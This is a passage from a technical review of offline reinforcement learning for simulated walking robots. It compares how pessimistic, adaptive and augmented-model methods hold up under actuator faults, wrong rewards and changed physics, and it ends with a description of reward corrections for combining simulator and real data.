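Offline reinforcement learning methods can rarely drop pessimism entirely when trained on narrow data, but they might be able to with more varied data. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2022 observation by Yarats and colleagues that sufficiently diverse data may reduce the need for pessimism.

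### Actuator faults that last a whole episode

Ayabe and colleagues made the most direct comparison of offline and online policies under faults. They trained BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL on D4RL data for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot with eight motors. They also trained the online algorithms SAC, TD3 and PPO (proximal policy optimization). They then tested each policy's walking with motors that delivered too much or too little torque. The error in each motor stayed constant throughout the episode.

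In the random condition, each motor's error was drawn uniformly from a range of up to 30 percent in either direction, or 50 percent on Ant. In the adversarial condition, a search method called differential evolution looked for the most damaging combination of errors within the same limits. It started with a population of random fault patterns (45 for Hopper, 90 for HalfCheetah and 120 for Ant). It created each new candidate by adding a scaled difference between two patterns to the most damaging one found so far, then mixing the result with an existing pattern. The candidate replaced the existing pattern if it lowered the policy's average return further. After 30 generations, the remaining patterns greatly reduced the policy's return. Unlike the gradient attacks on RORL, this search measured damage over whole episodes.

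The table gives average returns over the three algorithms in each group, with 1,000 test episodes per policy.

| Robot | Training | No fault | Random fault | Optimised fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Offline, expert data | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| | Offline, medium-expert data | 9,756 | 7,439 | 1,817 |
| | Offline, medium data | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 |
| | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
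| Ant | Offline, expert data | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| | Offline, medium-expert data | 4,323 | 3,483 | 1,459 |
| | Offline, medium data | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 |
| | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |
| Hopper | Offline, expert data | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| | Offline, medium-expert data | 2,289 | 1,359 | 462 |
| | Offline, medium data | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 |
| | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |

(For Hopper with medium-expert data, two of the published averages, 1,262 and 700, don't match the results of the individual algorithms. The table uses the averages of those results.)

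Offline policies trained on expert data lose most of their return under optimised faults. On HalfCheetah they keep about 6 percent, while the online policies keep 58 percent. On Ant their average return is negative. This can happen because the reward subtracts a penalty for torque, so a robot that thrashes about without moving forward loses points. On Hopper both groups keep only about 15 percent, so that task does little to distinguish them.

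The gap between offline and online policies is much smaller under random faults. Offline policies keep 72 percent of their return on HalfCheetah, compared with 83 percent for online policies. The figures are 69 and 74 percent on Ant, and 64 and 67 percent on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, the offline policies still have a higher absolute return than the online ones.

Ayabe and colleagues attribute the vulnerability mainly to the offline setting, but the offline and online policies they compare also differ in skill. Before any fault, the offline HalfCheetah policies have a 50 percent higher return than the online ones. A faster gait probably leaves less room for error, so an online policy trained to the same speed might be fragile too. Robustness also varies greatly among the online algorithms. Under optimised faults on HalfCheetah, PPO keeps 88 percent of its return, while SAC keeps 37 percent.

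The severity of the faults also matters. The researchers tested policies trained on expert data and chose fault levels at which those policies had already lost most of their return. Most importantly, the study has no offline baseline without pessimism, so the researchers can't separate the effect of pessimism from the effect of the data.

### The same algorithms on broader data

The results with medium data suggest that pessimism alone does not cause the collapse. On HalfCheetah, the same three pessimistic algorithms keep 59 percent of their return when they learn from medium data, about the same as the online group. On Ant and Hopper, they outscore the online group under optimised faults, even though they start from lower returns. The most closely matched pair is TD3+BC and TD3, the online algorithm it is based on. On HalfCheetah, TD3+BC with medium data keeps 62 percent of its return and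 TD3 keeps 52 percent.

Ayabe and colleagues attribute the improvement to the medium data's broader coverage. They pooled state-action pairs from the expert and medium datasets and sorted them into 100 clusters. The medium data was spread more evenly across them on HalfCheetah and Ant, but on Hopper the two datasets looked nearly identical. Switching from expert to medium data still raised Hopper's return under optimised faults from 376 to 649, so something other than coverage, as measured here, must have helped. The medium policies are slower, which may explain part of the improvement on every robot.

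Medium-expert data helps to separate the effect of coverage from that of speed. On Ant without faults, TD3+BC scored 4,715 after training on expert data and 4,588 after training on medium-expert data. Under optimised faults, the returns were −1,209 and 1,837. On HalfCheetah, the returns were 11,713 and 11,729 without faults, and 1,227 and 2,273 with them. Since the algorithm was the same and the fault-free returns were similar, the improvement under faults most likely came from the added data. A robot slowed by a weak motor may pass through postures that appear in the medium data but not in the expert data. However, the medium-expert set is also twice as large, and the quantity of data alone can matter, as it did for the Hopper policies trained on a tenth of their data.

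Coverage doesn't fully explain the results either. The medium-expert dataset includes the medium recordings, so it covers at least as much. Yet on HalfCheetah, the policies trained on it scored 1,817 under optimised faults, compared with 3,281 for those trained on medium data. A slower gait also seems to provide some protection.

### Altered actions with unaltered outcomes

Training in faulty environments is a standard defence in online reinforcement learning. Ayabe and colleagues tried an offline version by applying random or optimised faults to every action in the expert datasets, then training the offline algorithms on the altered data.

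Random alterations made little difference to robustness. Optimised alterations made the policies perform far worse, even on a robot with no fault. The average return fell from 10,814 to 857 on HalfCheetah and from 2,533 to 454 on Hopper.

The altered recordings are incorrect because the researchers changed the actions but not the next states or rewards. Suppose the expert sent a torque of 0.6 to a knee. With a 30 percent fault, the altered record pairs an action of 0.42 with the next state and reward that 0.6 produced. A policy that copies this action commands too little torque when the knee is healthy. When the knee is weak, the policy commands 0.42 and the knee delivers only 0.29. A weak knee needs a command of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, to deliver the expert's 0.6, so the alteration pushes the policy in the wrong direction. *Random* faults at test time improved the average returns of these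 policies on all three robots, presumably because some of the faults happened to cancel the distortion.

So the experiment doesn't show that offline data about faults is useless. Dividing the recorded torque by 0.7 instead of multiplying by it would have produced a correct record of a weak knee, as long as the motor could accept the larger command. A policy trained on both healthy and weak-knee records would still need a way to detect whether the knee was weak.

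### Fine-tuning with and without the penalty

*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, later work by part of the same group, supports its claim that conservatism is incompatible with robustness to action errors with a lemma. If compensating for a fault requires actions outside the region that the conservative constraint permits, a learner that obeys the constraint can't generally be expected to learn the compensation from clean data alone. This is true but conditional, as the paper acknowledges, because a dataset may already contain the necessary actions. The argument also relies on the data containing no faulty transitions, which removing the constraint wouldn't supply.

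The experiments start with TD3+BC policies trained on expert data. The researchers then dropped the cloning penalty and continued training online with TD3 for a million steps, either in the normal simulator or with faults. These are D4RL scores:

| Robot | Test | Offline only | Fine-tuned without faults | Fine-tuned with optimised faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | No fault | 111.1 | 88.5 | 84.3 |
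| | Optimised fault | 13.7 | 16.7 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | No fault | 96.6 | 92.7 | 89.7 |
| | Optimised fault | 12.1 | 41.0 | 55.3 |
| Ant | No fault | 119.9 | 127.7 | 130.0 |
| | Optimised fault | −21.0 | 32.9 | 91.6 |

Fine-tuning without faults considerably improved scores under faults on HalfCheetah and Ant, while fault-free performance changed little. This is consistent with the offline restrictions being harmful, but fine-tuning both removed the penalty and added new experience, so either could explain the improvement. On Hopper, fine-tuning without faults hardly helped, and only training with faults made a large difference.

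According to an appendix, the search for the test faults targeted the pretrained policy. A new search against a fine-tuned policy might well find worse faults, so the scores in the last two columns may overstate robustness. But the tests do show that the task was still possible when the offline policy collapsed, which most physics sweeps do not establish. After longer training, with a schedule that adjusted how often faults occurred, the ant scored 118.5 under the kind of fault that had reduced the pretrained policy to −21.0.

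Another appendix comes closest to isolating the effect of pessimism. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with faults but kept the cloning penalty, leaving all other settings the same. Learning was slower and the final scores were slightly lower, so the penalty did only a little harm once the learner had experience of faults. A penalty can probably do more harm offline. During fine-tuning, the stored actions include the learner's own recent attempts to compensate for faults, so staying close to them is less restrictive than staying close to the actions of an expert that never had a weak motor.

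Training on one kind of fault may not help with another. The researchers also tested faults that changed at every step, again aimed at the pretrained policy. The ant that had trained on constant faults scored 49.6, while the pretrained policy, which had not trained on any faults, scored 72.1.

### New environments

Other comparisons test policies in environments that the training data doesn't include. The best known is *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta et al., 2024). Ayabe and colleagues summarise it as finding that offline learning often underperforms in unseen environments, even with expert data, because coverage is limited and the learner can't explore. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, describe another of its findings, that popular offline algorithms do no better than behaviour cloning.

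The result for cloning is some evidence against the simple theory that pessimism hurts. Cloning ties the policy to the recorded actions more tightly than any of the usual penalties do, so it should generalise worst if staying close to the data is the main problem. The result doesn't show that pessimism helps either, because it could also come from cloning's avoidance of the errors in a learned Q-function.

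*Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) tested policies that learn from images on altered versions of a walker and a cheetah. DrQ+BC, an offline method with a behavior-cloning term, lost more performance than an earlier online method. On the walker, however, the two earned similar returns in the altered environments, so DrQ+BC's larger loss reflects its higher return in the original environment, much as on HalfCheetah. DrQ+BC also used less data, 1 million steps compared with 3.2 million for the online method. A model-based offline method trained on random data lost no performance on the altered robots.

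Weltevrede and colleagues varied the amount of pessimism in a task where a two-jointed arm has its shoulder somewhere on a circle and must reach the centre with its hand. They trained on four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and tested on the whole circle. To control the pessimism exactly, they trained a network to reproduce values that they had lowered by hand, by at most 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. The best possible return is about 1.

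With values lowered in the same way at all four positions, the return at new positions rose from 0.76 at the mildest setting to 0.99 at the two strongest. When the reductions differed between positions, the return fell from 0.76 to 0.23, although at the strongest setting the policy also did badly at the training positions. So extreme pessimism can be harmless if it treats equivalent situations alike, but uneven pessimism can greatly reduce the return.

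In ordinary offline learning, the penalty depends on coverage, so uneven data produces uneven pessimism. Data coverage and pessimism are therefore harder to separate than the experiment with λ suggests. Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL on expert recordings from a single shoulder position, and it scored 0.49 at new positions. Adding a loss that penalized different outputs for rotated copies of a state raised the score to 0.98. But the physics of the arm never changed, and the researchers knew the symmetry in advance, whereas no comparable symmetry connects a dry floor to an icy one.

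### Tolerance of wrong rewards

Pessimism clearly provides robustness in one setting, when the rewards in the dataset are wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline algorithms on datasets in which they had replaced every reward with zero, a random number, or the negative of the true reward. On Hopper, policies trained with one of these algorithms, ATAC, often did much better than the behaviour policy, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright longer. The effect occurred with several algorithms, including CQL and IQL, on dozens of datasets.

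With negated rewards, an online learner would score better by falling over at once, because every further step of good walking lowers its score. A pessimistic offline learner also assigns low values to anything outside the recordings, which favours policies that stay within them for as long as possible. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. It produces good behaviour when the data has what they call a positive bias, meaning that the policies that stay within the recordings also happen to perform well. Recordings of Hopper, for example, stop when it falls, so the longer ones tend to show good performance.

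A sufficiently pessimistic learner provably approximates the solution to a constrained problem, which is to maximise the recorded reward, whether or not that reward is correct, while staying within the states and actions that the data covers. Behaviour cloning doesn't account for long-term consequences, so it copies an action that appears in the data even if the action leads out of the data a few steps later.

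This tolerance of wrong rewards may not extend to wrong dynamics. Li and colleagues changed only the rewards, so the recorded next states were still correct and the learner could use them to work out which actions would keep it within the data. Their guarantee about staying within the data assumes that the dynamics remain the same. If the true chance of leaving the data is 0.01 percent per step, a robot has about a 90 percent chance of staying within it for 1,000 steps. If a weak knee raises the chance of leaving to 1 percent per step, the robot will almost certainly leave the data during those steps, even though the policy and its estimates haven't changed.

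Robustness to wrong rewards and robustness to changed physics may call for different data. Li and colleagues find that broad coverage can make offline learning more sensitive to wrong rewards, because it leaves the learner more ways to survive, including bad ones. For a robot with a weak motor, though, those extra options may include the recovery it needs.

### Varying pessimism under changed dynamics

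Experiments that vary the strength of pessimism and then measure return under changed dynamics are very hard to find. The one clear example is a small gridworld test by Hong and colleagues, in which the agent's moves slipped 30 percent of the time in the training environment and 15 percent in the test. They ran CQL at several strengths and judged it too conservative.

The test world is gentler than the training world, which makes caution look excessive. Even a perfect policy for 30 percent slip, learned with unlimited data and no pessimism, might stay farther from hazards than it needs to when the slip rate halves. The result doesn't show what pessimism does when conditions get worse. In the two-action example, too, the cautious choice was right only if the success rate fell far enough. Nobody seems to have tested pessimism under worse conditions on a simulated robot, such as one with a heavier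 torso or a weaker motor, although this would need little more than TD3+BC, a few values of λ and a parameter sweep.

There is stronger evidence that narrow data causes fragility than that pessimism does. Changing the dataset but not the pessimistic algorithms raised Ant's average return under faults from −1,280 to 1,459, whereas keeping the cloning penalty during fine-tuning lowered performance only slightly. The best evidence that pessimism helps comes from RORL's larger ensembles, but it concerns false observations, not changed physics. An engineer who expects motors to weaken would therefore probably gain more from recording some stumbles and recoveries than from adjusting the penalty.

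## Fixed and adaptive policies compared

Recordings of stumbles and recoveries are useful only if the policy can detect when to apply what it learned from them. A walker with a weak knee and a walker with a healthy one can have the same posture and speed. A fixed policy acts on the current state alone, so it sends both the same torques. An adaptive policy also uses what it has observed since deployment began. If the last twenty commands to the right knee each moved it less than usual, the policy can increase the torque. Nearly all the policies in the experiments so far were fixed.

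### Many environments behind one dataset

Ghosh and colleagues argue that offline policies should be adaptive even if nothing changes after the data is recorded, because acting produces more evidence about which of the possible environments the policy is in.

Let *M* be a candidate environment, meaning one complete set of dynamics and rewards. A prior distribution over candidates, combined with the dataset 𝒟, gives a posterior distribution P(*M* | 𝒟). A policy's score is its average return over that distribution:

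$$J_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

A robust method would take the minimum over the candidates instead.

This score equals the policy's expected return in an imaginary game. Each episode takes place in one environment drawn at random from the posterior. The robot can see its own state but not which environment it is in. A decision problem with a hidden part is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and this one is an *epistemic* POMDP because the hidden part is whatever the dataset left unknown. The best policy in a POMDP generally depends on history, because past observations carry information about the hidden part, so the best offline policy generally depends on history too.

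The policy doesn't need to store its whole history *h*. It needs only the current state and the relative belief,

$$b(h)(M) = \frac{P(M \mid h, \mathcal{D})}{P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}$$

which measures how much more or less likely each candidate has become since the episode began. It starts at 1 for every candidate. After each transition, the update multiplies it by the probability that the candidate gave to what actually happened, then rescales:

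$$b'(M) \propto P_M(r, s' \mid s, a)\; b(M)$$

The driver who learned a city from recorded trips might have two candidates, one where the side street is clear and one where it is blocked. An adaptive driver can enter the side street, see a queue and turn back to the main road.

### Four doors and fifty steps

In Ghosh and colleagues' clearest example, an agent has 50 steps to leave a room with four doors, three of them locked. A picture of an airplane, car, ship or truck shows which door is open. The agent can always see the picture, so nothing is hidden, but an agent trained on a limited set of pictures will misread some new ones.

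Suppose that for one picture the learner gives the doors probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 of being the unlocked one, and that the agent has time for four attempts. A deterministic fixed policy walks to the first door. If that door is locked, the agent is still in the same place with the same picture in view, so it keeps trying the same door until time runs out. It escapes 50 percent of the time.

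With an adaptive policy, finding the first door locked rules out one candidate, the probabilities of the other three rescale to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent tries the second door. Overall, it escapes within two attempts 80 percent of the time, within three 95 percent of the time, and always within four, with an average of 1.75 attempts.

Choosing at random can partly make up for a policy's lack of memory. A policy that picks a door at random before each attempt, always using the original odds, escapes about 78 percent of the time. It doesn't escape more often because it sometimes retries doors it has already found locked.

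More pessimism doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Suppose one Q-function assigns 10 to a step right and 0 to a step up, a second assigns the reverse, and both assign 4 to staying put. Each step has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0, which is less than 4, and the agent stays put. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, a conservative ensemble tended to get stuck this way before trying any door, and it did worse than a single Q-function.

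### How far behind a fixed policy can fall

The formal result concerns a corridor with positions from −*n* to *n*. The agent starts in the middle and loses 1 point per step until it leaves. The exit is at one end, but the dataset contains no visits to either end, so the posterior probability that the exit is there is one half for each end.

The best adaptive policy walks *n* steps to the right and, if it finds no exit, walks 2*n* steps back to the other end. It takes either *n* or 3*n* steps, so its average return is −2*n*. A fixed policy has only one rule for each position. If it always goes right, the agent never gets out when the exit is on the left. To reach both ends, the agent has to move at random, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that no fixed policy can average better than −*n*²/2.

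With *n* = 100, the adaptive policy needs 200 steps on average, while every fixed policy needs at least 5,000. Tossing a fair coin at each position would take 30,000. The ratio grows with the length of the corridor, so a fixed policy can be worse by any factor, no matter how pessimistic or optimistic its training was. The theorem shows that such problems exist, but it doesn't establish whether walking is one of them.

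### Putting the belief into an algorithm

A learner can't list every environment that fits a million transitions, so Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, APE-V (adaptive policies with ensembles of value functions), represents the posterior by a small ensemble of Q-functions. Each Q-function stands for one candidate environment, and the belief is a list of weights on these Q-functions. The weights are equal at the start of an episode and always add up to 1.

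The exact update needs the probability of each transition, which a Q-function doesn't provide. APE-V uses the Q-function's own error as a stand-in. Let *e_k* be the gap between member *k*'s value for the step just taken and the reward received plus its discounted value for the next state. The new weights are

$$b'_k \propto b_k \exp(-e_k^2)$$

If two members start with equal weights and their errors are 0.5 and 2, the weights after one step are about 0.98 and 0.02.

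The policy takes the state and the weights as input, and training adjusts it to maximise the weighted average of the Q-functions. Training uses many randomly drawn sets of weights so that the policy learns how to act under any belief it may reach. The Q-functions also take the weights as input, and their targets account for how the next transition will change the weights. An action's estimated value can therefore include the benefit of the information it yields.

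With five Q-functions, APE-V had the highest success rate on the locked-doors task. Applying the belief update only at test time, to an ensemble trained without it, also helped a lot, but less than full APE-V. APE-V often escaped even when only one of the five Q-functions had classified the picture correctly. It also tended to shorten its route by trying nearby doors first instead of strictly following the order of likelihood.

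The gains were smaller in a maze game, where each learner trained on recordings from either 200 or 1,000 mazes and then had to solve new ones. With 200 training mazes, APE-V solved 31 percent of the new ones, compared with 23 percent for a conservative ensemble and 24 percent for a learner without an ensemble. With 1,000, APE-V solved 79 percent and the other two solved 75 percent, a difference no larger than the standard deviation across seeds.

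On D4RL, Ghosh and colleagues compared APE-V mainly with SAC-N, the family of pessimistic ensembles that includes SAC-10. APE-V averaged 81.1 on five medium and medium-replay datasets, against 80.0 for SAC-N. On the three medium-expert datasets it averaged 105.7 against 109.6, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the two as equivalent there. They call the overall improvement on D4RL relatively minor, and suggest that an agent trained on these datasets rarely has several distinct strategies to choose between. The members of APE-V's ensemble were themselves SAC-N agents with different values of N, so adapting during an episode largely changed the degree of pessimism.

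### Adaptation without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an adaptive learner can do without any pessimism. In its simplest example, a learner pulls one of two levers 100 times. The dataset contains only the first lever, which gives a reward half the time. Predictions from an ensemble of reward models vary about ten times as much for the second lever as for the first, so a large enough penalty on that variation makes the learner always choose the first. A Bayesian learner tries the second lever and then keeps pulling whichever gives more reward.

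Suppose the learner needs ten pulls to decide. If the second lever pays out 20 percent of the time, the learner collects about 47 payouts instead of 50. If the second lever pays out 80 percent of the time, it collects about 80. Experimenting is worthwhile here because the learner has 90 pulls left to use what it found. It would be much less useful if the learner chose only once.

Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies the same idea to simulated robots. It trains 100 models of the dynamics on the dataset, picks one at random for each simulated rollout and keeps it until the rollout ends. The policy is a recurrent network whose memory lets it use the whole history, so it can learn during training to identify which model it is in.

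Without a penalty, the overestimation that pessimism was designed to prevent comes back. NEUBAY controls it by simulating much further ahead than most model-based methods do. After *H* simulated steps, the training target for a Q-value is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \hat{r}_{j+1} + \gamma^H Q$$

where the rewards come from the model and only the final *Q* comes from the error-prone network. With a discount factor of 0.99, that last term has a weight of 95 percent after 5 steps and less than 8 percent after 256. A rollout stops when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset, so some caution remains in where the algorithm simulates. A stricter threshold shortened the rollouts and reduced the average score on D4RL's walking and running tasks from 80.1 to 22.5.

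NEUBAY, which drops the penalty, scored 80.1, below the best conservative method's 83.6. On NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data from the same robots, it scored 64.7 against 73.3. It was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with low quality or moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage.

The more informative results come from changing one part of the algorithm at a time. The scores are averages, and the last two rows leave out tasks on which the method scored zero.

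| Benchmark | Full history, no penalty | Current state only, no penalty | Full history, mild penalty | Full history, heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 75.8 | 79.8 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 66.8 | 61.5 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (Adroit) | 42.2 | 36.4 | 33.7 | 34.1 |
| Ant in a maze (AntMaze) | 43.2 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 12.0 |

The first two columns compare an adaptive policy with a fixed one. The rest of the algorithm is almost the same, though the researchers retuned the proportion of real data for the fixed version. Memory made a very large difference in the maze, a moderate one for the robot hand, and little for walking and running. On NeoRL, the fixed policy was slightly better.

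The penalty had some large effects that don't show in the averages. On Hopper's medium dataset, a well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, so the 100 models had evidently overestimated how well actions missing from the data would work. The best penalty strength varied by dataset, and Ni and colleagues chose NEUBAY's two other main settings by testing in the true simulator, which an engineer with only recorded data couldn't do.

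### When the environment has changed since the recording

All of these experiments kept the physics the same. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a position paper by Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), treats incomplete data and changed test conditions as separate reasons for adaptation. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem covers only incomplete data, because it assumes that the true environment is among those consistent with the dataset.

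If the walker's knee has worn since the data was recorded, a candidate model with a worn knee has a posterior probability close to zero, for the same reason that RAMBO's set of models excludes ice. If the ensemble has no such model, reweighting cannot add one. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one can also hide the problem. If one candidate gives the observed step a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the first ends up with 99.9 percent of the belief, even though neither describes the worn knee.

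The argument for adaptation would apply again if the designer used a prior that allows the environment to change between recording and deployment. But the designer would have to choose that prior without evidence from the dataset, just as they would have to choose the radius of an uncertainty set.

The position paper proposes that offline training should produce a policy that is good at improving later. The policy should keep a memory, leave some probability on untried actions, and correct itself when an action fails. On this view, heavy conservatism can slow later fine-tuning, because a policy that almost never takes an action is slow to discover that the action is useful. The paper reports no experiments of its own and lists as an open question how theoretical guarantees should change when test conditions shift.

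### Augmented world models

In *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment* (2021), Ball, Lu and colleagues had already tried one way to supply the missing candidates. They first trained MOPO on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data and tested it on a grid of 49 combinations of body mass and joint damping, with both varied between 0.25 and 1.75 times their normal values. In one corner of the grid, the return was often below 1,000 and the robot hardly ran.

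The paper's abstract reports a loss of up to 90 percent for existing methods. That figure describes the worst cases, and the grid covers only MOPO. Some mild changes, such as making the body 25 percent lighter, slightly raised MOPO's return.

Their method, AugWM, learns a model of the dynamics from the dataset and then distorts it during policy training. If the robot goes from state *s* to *s′*, the distorted next state is

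$$s + z \odot (s' - s)$$

where *z* contains one random multiplier for each entry of the state. If the knee originally bends by 4 degrees and its multiplier is 0.75, it now bends by 3, as a weaker or stiffer knee might. The policy receives *z* as an extra input, called the context, and learns to act differently for different multipliers.

At deployment nobody knows *z*, so the algorithm estimates it at every step:

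1. Fit a simple linear model to the states observed so far in the episode, and use it to predict the next change in state.
2. Use the original learned model to predict the change that the old physics would have produced.
3. Divide the first prediction by the second, entry by entry, and give the result to the policy as *z*.

Every entry in the estimate starts at 1, which represents unchanged physics. The linear model became accurate in under 100 steps, and the procedure needs no rewards at test time.

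AugWM raised the average return over the grid on HalfCheetah from 1,590 to 2,885 with medium-expert data and from 3,447 to 3,948 with medium-replay data. With medium data it made practically no difference (2,954 and 2,967). On the walker, which was tested on a smaller grid of 25 combinations, the return with medium-expert data rose from 1,062 to 2,521.

These gains combine the effects of AugWM's training under varied physics and its adaptation at test time. Ball and colleagues separated the two by testing the trained policy with its context held at 1, which turns it into a fixed policy.

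| Change at test time | MOPO | AugWM, context stuck at 1 | AugWM, context estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, mass and damping | 1,634 | 1,715 | 1,804 |
| Ant, one crippled leg | 1,370 | 1,572 | 1,680 |
| Ant, two crippled legs | 700 | 697 | 795 |
| HalfCheetah, larger limbs | 4,891 | 5,194 | 4,968 |
| HalfCheetah, smaller limbs | 5,151 | 5,488 | 5,263 |

Estimating the context raised the ant's score by about 100 points in each test. On HalfCheetah with altered limbs, it lowered the score by about 225 points, so the fixed policy was better there. In the earlier grid with medium-replay data, adaptation accounted for about 80 of the roughly 500 points gained over MOPO. Most of the improvement in that test therefore came from training under varied physics, which a fixed policy can use too.

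Adaptation was more impressive when the physics changed during an episode. After 500 steps, the researchers cut HalfCheetah's mass by a quarter and its damping by half. MOPO kept applying the same forces and fell forward. AugWM's reward dropped at first, then rose above its earlier level as the policy took advantage of the lighter body.

Distorting both the current and the next state, by multiplying them by *z*, made robustness worse than MOPO's, probably because it resembles a badly scaled sensor more than a changed body. The distortion that worked can only stretch or shrink a movement that the model already predicts. If the model predicts that a planted foot stays still, no multiplier will make it slide, as it might on ice. Ball and colleagues suggest that the altered limbs may have fallen outside the range of their distortions, or that the linear model was too simple to capture them.

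### A fixed policy chosen for the worst case

More recent work shows that a policy trained for changed physics doesn't have to be adaptive. A behaviour foundation model is a single network trained on varied, reward-free recordings. It can produce many behaviours, and a short list of numbers called a task vector selects one of them. Given a few expert demonstrations, the standard method picks the task vector that produces actions closest to the expert's on average.

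In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026) infer the task for the worst case and leave the network unchanged. They assume that changed physics could make some situations the expert faced more common than they were in the demonstrations.

Suppose the demonstrations are 95 percent ordinary strides and 5 percent near-falls. One task vector has an error of 0.1 on strides and 2.0 on near-falls, and a second has 0.3 and 0.5. The first has the lower average error, 0.195 against 0.31. But if near-falls could rise to 25 percent, their average errors would be 0.575 and 0.35, so the robust method picks the second, and the resulting policy stays the same throughout deployment.

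The faster of their two algorithms allows the distribution of situations to shift by a total variation distance of up to γε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest permitted change in the dynamics at each step. With γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.001 allows a shift of about 10 percent, and an ε of 0.01 allows 99 percent, which is almost no restriction. The slower algorithm is limited to distributions that some set of dynamics could produce, so it is less likely to optimize for impossible ones.

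Agrawal and colleagues report large and consistent improvements over the standard method in three simulated environments with altered dynamics. They also point out that earlier adaptive versions of these models, which used memory or an estimate of the dynamics, needed training data from many sets of dynamics, while theirs needs data from only one. AugWM also trains an adaptive policy on data from one set of dynamics, by generating the variation itself. Agrawal and colleagues mainly compared their method with the standard method and with robust methods that learn a single task, so their results don't show that robust fixed policies outperform adaptive ones.

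### The case for fixed caution

An adaptive policy learns from its mistakes, so it has an advantage only if the episode continues after them. If a wrong door in the locked-doors example set off an alarm that ended the episode, both policies would escape 50 percent of the time, because the agent would discover its mistake too late to act on it. Similarly, if the corridor had a pit at the wrong end, the adaptive policy could not walk back. D4RL's walker has the same problem, since a fall ends the episode. In their position paper, Ni and colleagues recommend judging policies over several episodes, with memory carried from one to the next. The policy could then learn from a fall, provided that the robot can still walk afterwards.

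Maximising average return can also justify risks that a robot's owner wouldn't accept. Suppose an untried gait has a 95 percent chance of adding 10 to the return and a 5 percent chance of breaking a leg, which counts as −100. The expected gain is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so the Bayesian policy tries it, but someone with only one robot might reasonably prefer the old gait. The risk comes from maximising the average, not from the policy's memory. The position paper accepts that an adaptive policy can be risk-averse and that some conservatism may still be necessary, and the NEUBAY study advises restoring penalties where safety comes first.

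An adaptive policy's estimate of the physics may be wrong, as it apparently was for HalfCheetah's altered limbs. The estimate may also come too late. AugWM's linear model needed up to 100 steps of data, and a walker with a badly weakened knee might fall within its first few strides. If the policy infers the physics from its sensors, sensor noise could also cause it to adjust for a change in the body that hasn't happened. A fixed policy doesn't make such adjustments, although it still acts on the noisy reading.

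A policy can be cautious about untried actions and still adapt to changed physics. AugWM kept MOPO's penalty on uncertain predictions throughout training, and its policy adjusted to the lighter body mid-run.

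## Training on real data together with an imperfect simulator

AugWM had to generate altered physics artificially because all its data came from one set of dynamics. Many engineers also have a simulator of their robot, which can produce any amount of data, though its physics are somewhat wrong. The simulator is the source domain, and the real robot, where data is scarce and the policy has to work, is the target domain. In one experiment below, the target data came from about 90 seconds of a person driving a robot.

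The source can also be a second fixed dataset. *DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who has few records of one patient but many records of other patients with the same illness, who respond to treatment a little differently.

### Why pooling the data misleads

Running an ordinary offline algorithm on pooled real and simulated data can carry the simulator's errors into the policy. Suppose a certain knee torque leaves a simulated walker upright, in a state with value 80, but makes the real walker stumble into a state with value 20. If the pool holds ten simulated copies of this step for every real one, the learner's estimate is about (10 × 80 + 20)/11 ≈ 75. The policy will then favour a torque that makes the real robot stumble. Pessimism doesn't help, because it penalises actions that the data covers poorly, and the pool covers this step thoroughly.

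In a deterministic target environment, taking the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. A learner can therefore evaluate a policy without error as long as the policy keeps to recorded target transitions. Liu and colleagues show that this guarantee does not extend to source transitions, because the same action in the same state may lead to a different next state in the target. Standard offline methods check only whether the data contains a state-action pair. Liu and colleagues argue that a learner should also check whether the recorded next state is likely in the target.

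### Correcting the reward

DARC, an online method that Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds this check into the reward. To the reward of each source transition, it adds

$$\Delta r = \log \frac{P_{\text{tar}}(s' \mid s,a)}{P_{\text{src}}(s' \mid s,a)}$$

where $P_{\text{tar}}$ and $P_{\text{src}}$ are the target and source dynamics. The learner knows neither probability, but it can estimate their ratio by training two classifiers to tell target data from source data. One classifier sees the state, action and next state, and gives a probability *p* that the transition came from the target. The other sees only the state and action, and gives a probability *q*. By Bayes' rule,

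$$\Delta r = \log \frac{p}{1-p} - \log \frac{q}{1-q}$$

If *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.5, the correction is log(0.25) − log(1), or about −1.39. The state and action are equally common in both datasets, but this outcome is a quarter as likely in the target.

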